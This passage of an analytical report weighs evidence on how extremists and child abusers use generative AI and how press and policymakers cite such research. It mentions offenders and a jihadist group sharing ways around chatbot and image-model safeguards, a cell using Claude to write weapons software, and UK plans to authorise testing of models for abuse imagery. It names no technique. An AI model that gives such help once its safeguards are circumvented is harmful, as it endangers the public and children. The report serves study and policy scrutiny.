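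In September 2025 Marzuk and Green reported that Qimam had moved "from curiosity to active, strategic use". Since the spring it had published an Arabic guide to a web browser's AI safety features, an English infographic about the future of AI, and introductory material in Bengali, a language in which it had not published about AI before. It had also recommended a privacy-focused AI assistant. The analysts saw a long-term plan, with a different message for each audience. But all of this is writing about AI, and it doesn't show that Qimam planned to use AI for recruitment or that supporters followed its advice. Recommending an assistant because it promises not to keep conversations also fits the earlier distrust.

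Qimam wasn't the first to publish such advice. According to Bolpagni's *AI-powered Translation* (2025), a pro-Islamic State media house published a guide in 2023 that also covered protecting users' privacy. That same year, Islamic State's Afghan-based branch, Islamic State Khorasan Province, issued AI courses for propagandists. AI-made news bulletins followed in March and May 2024. Bolpagni also described a supporter who, in May 2025, used a free speech-recognition model to add English subtitles to an Arabic propaganda video. The supporter posted the video in a chat room with more than 10,800 users, where another member praised the translation. Translation may matter more than striking images, because it brings existing propaganda to new readers at almost no cost.

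### Has adoption been rapid?

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps online services deal with terrorist content, was early to collect AI-made material in bulk. Its November 2023 report, *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, describes an archive of more than 5,000 items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. The organisation called this "a fraction of this kind of material available on the internet", which could mean either that there was much more AI-made propaganda than the archive held or that AI-made items were only a small part of all extremist propaganda. It judged that extremists were mainly using AI to add to and speed up human work, and described the activity as early adoption and experimentation.

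Nearly two years later, Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, still found adoption "largely ad hoc and experimental". Thirteen days after the article came out, Marzuk and Green declared that Qimam's publications were "not isolated experiments". Wells relied partly on a study of X posts by British far-right groups and personalities, which found generative AI content in only about 2% of posts between January and May 2025. Wells still considered AI propaganda more widespread on the far right than among jihadists.

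That 2% is the most useful number in the debate because it is a share of a known total, but it covers only one country, one platform and five months. It may also be too low, because researchers can rarely tell that a chatbot drafted a paragraph, though they can often recognise an AI-made picture.

Wells also pointed out that adoption had not grown steadily. Islamic State Khorasan Province's AI news presenters attracted wide attention in 2024 but never became a standard format, and most propagandists went on making audio, video and images with established tools. Bolpagni looked at the same bulletins and saw a movement that kept ahead of new technology. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a group can try something early and then not continue. But the lack of repetition counts against ActiveFence's claim of *rapid adoption*.

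Criminals took up AI faster than terrorists. Wells considered several reasons why terrorists might have lagged behind and found most of them weak. Many of the tools are free and easy to use, so cost and difficulty don't explain much. Moderators struggle to remove ordinary propaganda, so they are unlikely to be stopping the AI-made kind. Ageing leadership doesn't explain much either, because old, hierarchical criminal groups have adopted AI. The remaining possible explanations are that terrorists object to AI on ideological grounds or are satisfied with the methods they already have.

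The same article lists three violent incidents in 2025 that involved AI. One person used it to plan an explosion in Las Vegas and died by suicide there. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used it to draft a manifesto and prepare for a school stabbing. In New York, a suspect arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks claimed to have used AI to help make it. Wells found no sign in the public record that AI gave any of them an ability they would have struggled to get elsewhere, and doubted that at least two of the cases were terrorism. As daily chatbot use grows, more attackers will have used one, so a rise in such cases won't by itself show that AI is making attacks easier.

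ActiveFence and Wells disagree about who is using AI. ActiveFence referred to official media, whereas Wells attributed most Islamic State-related activity to supporters. The Qimam guide doesn't prove ActiveFence right, because GNET's researchers classed its publisher as unofficial. On other points, the two address different questions. Marzuk and Green recorded what one publisher said about AI and collected examples of its use, while Wells asked whether AI had changed what terrorists can do, and extremists could use AI every day yet gain little from it.

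Some newer evidence supports ActiveFence. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) described militant groups' growing use of AI to make realistic photographs and video. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, argued that AI was starting to change extremist methods directly, though the full effects might take years to observe. The best evidence on propaganda comes from *An 'Ode to Violence'* (Lucini, 2026), which is based on monitoring of far-right and jihadist communities and an online subculture fascinated by mass killers. In all three, users repeatedly turned to the same AI video tool to make famous attackers dance, often with the number of their victims on screen. Wells had found this kind of repetition missing, though Lucini describes it as "recurrent and common" without measuring its share of output. A few months later, Alice also described AI-made videos celebrating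 attackers.

*Extremists are using AI to build propaganda — and plan attacks* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, adds evidence about planning. It quotes ISD researcher Moustafa Ayad, who described jihadist uses ranging from memes and dance videos to a group that tries to get past chatbots' safeguards for help with attacks. The short published account doesn't give the group's size or show whether its attempts succeeded.

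Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a more serious case, involving a cell in northern Yemen. It is one of six instances counted in TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* in which people used Claude to write software for conventional weapons. Anthropic did not name the parties, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but a November GNET article (2026) linked the cell to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the north. The Houthis have territory and a missile programme, so the case is weak evidence of what a lone attacker or a small group could do. Analysts who watch propaganda channels would probably miss such a team, just as those who watch forums tend to miss the more capable cybercriminals.

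## How have the press and policymakers used the research?

Journalists reported ActiveFence's findings within days of the May 2023 press release, and some checked or extended them. Policymakers have used the research much less visibly. Several prominent policy papers on the misuse of AI rely on other organisations, and a British minister answering questions about AI-generated CSAM in the House of Lords in 2025 cited the IWF.

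### Reporting that added evidence

Bloomberg News did the most to make the company's figures checkable by publishing the counts that ActiveFence probably used to calculate the 172% increase. Its reporters also found a paedophile forum on the open web where someone had posted a guide to making fake abuse images with Stable Diffusion in October 2022, two months after the model came out. One guide is limited evidence, but it didn't come from ActiveFence, and it fits the company's account of offenders teaching one another. Stability AI told Bloomberg that it had spent seven months adding filters and removing explicit images from its training data. Bloomberg also reported both Jager's prediction of growth and the more cautious view of NCMEC's lawyer.

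The Washington Post's June 2023 story, which DFA reprinted, used ActiveFence's research in only two paragraphs of a long article. The Post also reported things that ActiveFence could not have learned by watching offenders' forums. Its reporters read conversations among people testing Stable Diffusion, who had worried for months that someone would use it to imitate children's faces and bodies. Two Justice Department officials told the paper that such images were illegal even if the child did not exist, but they could not cite a case in which prosecutors had charged anyone with creating one. Some legal analysts were less sure, because the Supreme Court had struck down parts of a ban on "virtual" child pornography in 2002.

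ActiveFence had said in May that the images it counted appeared to be AI-made and did not show real people being harmed. Someone who read only that could easily have concluded that AI-generated CSAM has no real victims. The Post corrected this impression a month later by drawing on wider sources. Portnoff, of Thorn, told the paper about offenders who had trained a model on photographs of abused children to make new sexual images of those same children. Both statements can be true, because the two organisations may have looked at different files.

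In 2024, TechCrunch also tried some of the workarounds from the music research and published details that ActiveFence's download page leaves out.

### How the claims changed in retelling

Help Net Security's *Generative AI* closely follows ActiveFence's press release, *Generative AI is the new attack vector for platforms*. It repeats, without questioning them, the 172% increase with no starting number and a poll in which apparently no respondent was uninterested in AI. It quotes only ActiveFence's chief executive. It does leave out one part of the release, the list of services the company was launching for AI developers. Editors normally cut such material as advertising, but this cut also removed the clearest sign that the company was selling a remedy for the problem it described.

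MarTech Series carried the press release, *Generative AI is the New Attack Vector for Platforms*, under the company's own headline, which ends "According to ActiveFence Threat Intelligence". Reprinting a release is hardly journalism, but readers could at least see where the claims came from.

The Post gave the forum poll's figure of roughly 80% as a share of respondents, not of the forum's 3,000 members. The Decoder's *AI-generated child abuse images pose new problems for investigators*, which summarises the Post's story, omits this distinction. It describes "one forum with more than 3,000 participants" and says that about 80% had used or planned to use an image generator this way. A reader would naturally conclude that about 2,400 people had said yes, which nobody had reported.

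### What policy documents cite

WeProtect Global Alliance brings together more than 250 governments, companies and other organisations to combat the online sexual abuse of children. None of the 487 references in its *Global Threat Assessment 2023* (2023) is to ActiveFence. The assessment does cite the Post's story, to support a statement that cases of offenders using generative AI had been increasing since early 2023. ActiveFence may have contributed to that statement, since the story quoted Jager. But the story also quoted Thorn and NCMEC, and the assessment used neither the poll nor the 172% figure.

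WeProtect used two other sources to gauge the scale of the problem. Researchers at Stanford and Thorn had found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the CSAM files in a sample of offender communities, though the volume had risen steadily since August 2022. The IWF had investigated 29 reports of suspected AI-generated material over five weeks and confirmed seven. These numbers are much less dramatic than ActiveFence's, but policymakers could see from them that the problem was still small and growing. WeProtect used them to argue that developers should design their tools with children's safety in mind from the start. It suggested removing sexual content from training data and watermarking generated images so that platforms could detect them.

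WeProtect was willing to use commercial data. Its report's executive summary includes a finding from Crisp, a risk-intelligence company, that offenders on gaming platforms can draw a child into a high-risk grooming conversation in as little as 19 seconds, and in 45 minutes on average. The report doesn't give the number of conversations behind the average, so poor documentation can't be the whole reason ActiveFence is absent from it. Crisp contributed to the report, which probably mattered more.

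In April 2025, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit through which more than 30 technology platforms work together, published a policy paper titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Saltman and Gilmour, 2025). The paper gives racist AI-made music as an example of extremist propaganda. It credits Lopes rather than ActiveFence, though ActiveFence had reported on such music six months before Lopes did. This isn't surprising, because GNET, whose work informed the paper, is GIFCT's academic arm and had published Lopes's study. The study was also better documented than ActiveFence's report.

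The body of Saltman and Gilmour's paper does not mention ActiveFence. ActiveFence's research could still have influenced it indirectly, because Saltman and Gilmour attributed several of their examples to an online discussion among 40 unnamed researchers, practitioners, and representatives of technology companies and the UN. They recommended that AI developers share what works and agree on a common way to classify how violent groups use their systems. They also wanted research comparing what extremists do with AI to similar activity without it, a comparison missing from ActiveFence's published work on extremists.

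Bracket Foundation's *Generative AI*, a September 2024 report prepared with the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, draws on interviews with 17 experts and surveys of 107 police officers and 103 parents, teachers and other caregivers. The executive summary doesn't mention ActiveFence. Its main statistic on AI, the 4,700 reports for 2023, comes from an NCMEC official's testimony to the US House of Representatives. It recommends that developers stop their models from producing explicit content, that governments update their laws, and that police forces share information about new methods. The researchers also reviewed news coverage, through which a company's figure could enter a UN-backed report without anyone examining the research behind it.

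Aoukar, Maddox and Apple repeated most of these recommendations in *Generative AI*, a shorter article that UNICRI published in January 2026, and also did not cite ActiveFence. Their article shows that official figures can be distorted when repeated, too. They wrote that 67,000 of NCMEC's reports in 2024 "included verified AI-generated CSAM", although companies tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form for several other reasons. Their footnote cites testimony from March 2024, before most of that year's reports were made.

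WeProtect Global Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence and GenAI*, a web page for policymakers, has a similar fault. It lists more than 20,000 "AI-generated child abuse images" from one forum in one month. The IWF had found that many AI-generated images there in total, but its analysts judged fewer than 3,000 of them to be criminal.

The World Childhood Foundation's online research library lists ActiveFence's report on child predators, along with work by Bracket and UNICRI. The listing doesn't show that any official read the report or acted on it.

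These are only a few documents, and a regulator's consultation or a submission to a legislature might well cite the company. ActiveFence also works directly with platforms and AI developers, which talk to governments themselves, and any influence it has through them wouldn't appear in citations. Still, anyone who claims that the research has shaped policy needs evidence, and direct citations are scarce.

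### Why ministers cite the IWF

On 30 April 2025 the House of Lords discussed AI-generated CSAM without mentioning ActiveFence, according to Hansard's *AI* (2025). The Labour peer Lady Berger asked the government about the subject, and the minister replied with figures from the IWF's annual report and praised the charity's work. The minister also described the government's Crime and Policing Bill, which would make it a crime to make or adapt AI models to generate abuse imagery. Another peer said that the IWF and the Children's Commissioner had called for a ban on nudification apps, and asked whether ministers would agree to one. The minister said they were looking at options.

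The IWF has advantages as a source for lawmakers because it is legally allowed to view the material. It sorts images into the categories of British criminal law, so ministers can tell which ones the existing offences cover. It also explains how it identifies synthetic images, which allowed Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) to report that analysts look for obvious mistakes in the picture and take account of what victims say.

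The IWF also reports every year, so peers can use its figures to hold ministers to account. Lady Berger, for example, asked what the government would do to ensure that the next annual report showed a significant reduction. Peers can't do the same with a percentage from ActiveFence, because nobody outside the company can identify the forum it came from.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is not a neutral observer. It campaigns for particular laws, and its report *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) uses alarming remarks from offenders' forums to argue for safer design, much as ActiveFence does. The report is based mainly on IWF analysts' own findings, so a minister who relies on it is unlikely to encounter ActiveFence's research through it.

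Reliable figures can also be misunderstood. The minister mentioned the increase in AI-generated material and then immediately cited "over 424,000 reports in 2024", a total that covers suspected abuse imagery of every kind. A listener who took the 424,000 to be about AI would have been badly misled, because the IWF confirmed only about 7,000 AI-generated images and videos that year. Reports and images are different units, so dividing one number by the other would not give AI's share of the total.

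ActiveFence reported in May 2023 that offenders were writing tutorials on generative AI. Two years later, the minister told the Lords that the government would extend the existing offence on "paedophile manuals" to cover AI-generated CSAM. The timing suggests that ActiveFence may have influenced the decision, but the government could also have learned about the problem from other sources. Bloomberg had found a guide independently, and WeProtect Global Alliance reported in 2023 that IWF analysts had found one as well.

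One peer asked how ministers were looking for new threats to stay ahead of offenders, and the minister gave no specifics. A company like ActiveFence could probably help most with this. Its analysts noticed in early 2023 that offenders were sharing ways around safeguards, before anyone had good counts, and a government that wants early warnings has to accept some evidence of this kind. The government could ask to see the underlying records in confidence, which newspaper readers can't do.

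### Testing models for abuse imagery

British law makes it hard to test whether an AI model will produce child sexual abuse material. The minister told the Lords that creating an abuse image is illegal whether or not AI is used. If a tester asks a model for such an image and the safeguard fails, the test itself may produce illegal material.

In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce CSAM. The scheme depended on Parliament passing the bill. The government gave the IWF as an example of a possible tester and did not name ActiveFence.

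ActiveFence would be a plausible candidate, since it already tests models commercially, but that doesn't show it has taken part. The results would be most useful to lawmakers if testers published how many attempts they made on each model and how many succeeded, because forum monitoring and the IWF's counts can't show how easily a particular product fails.
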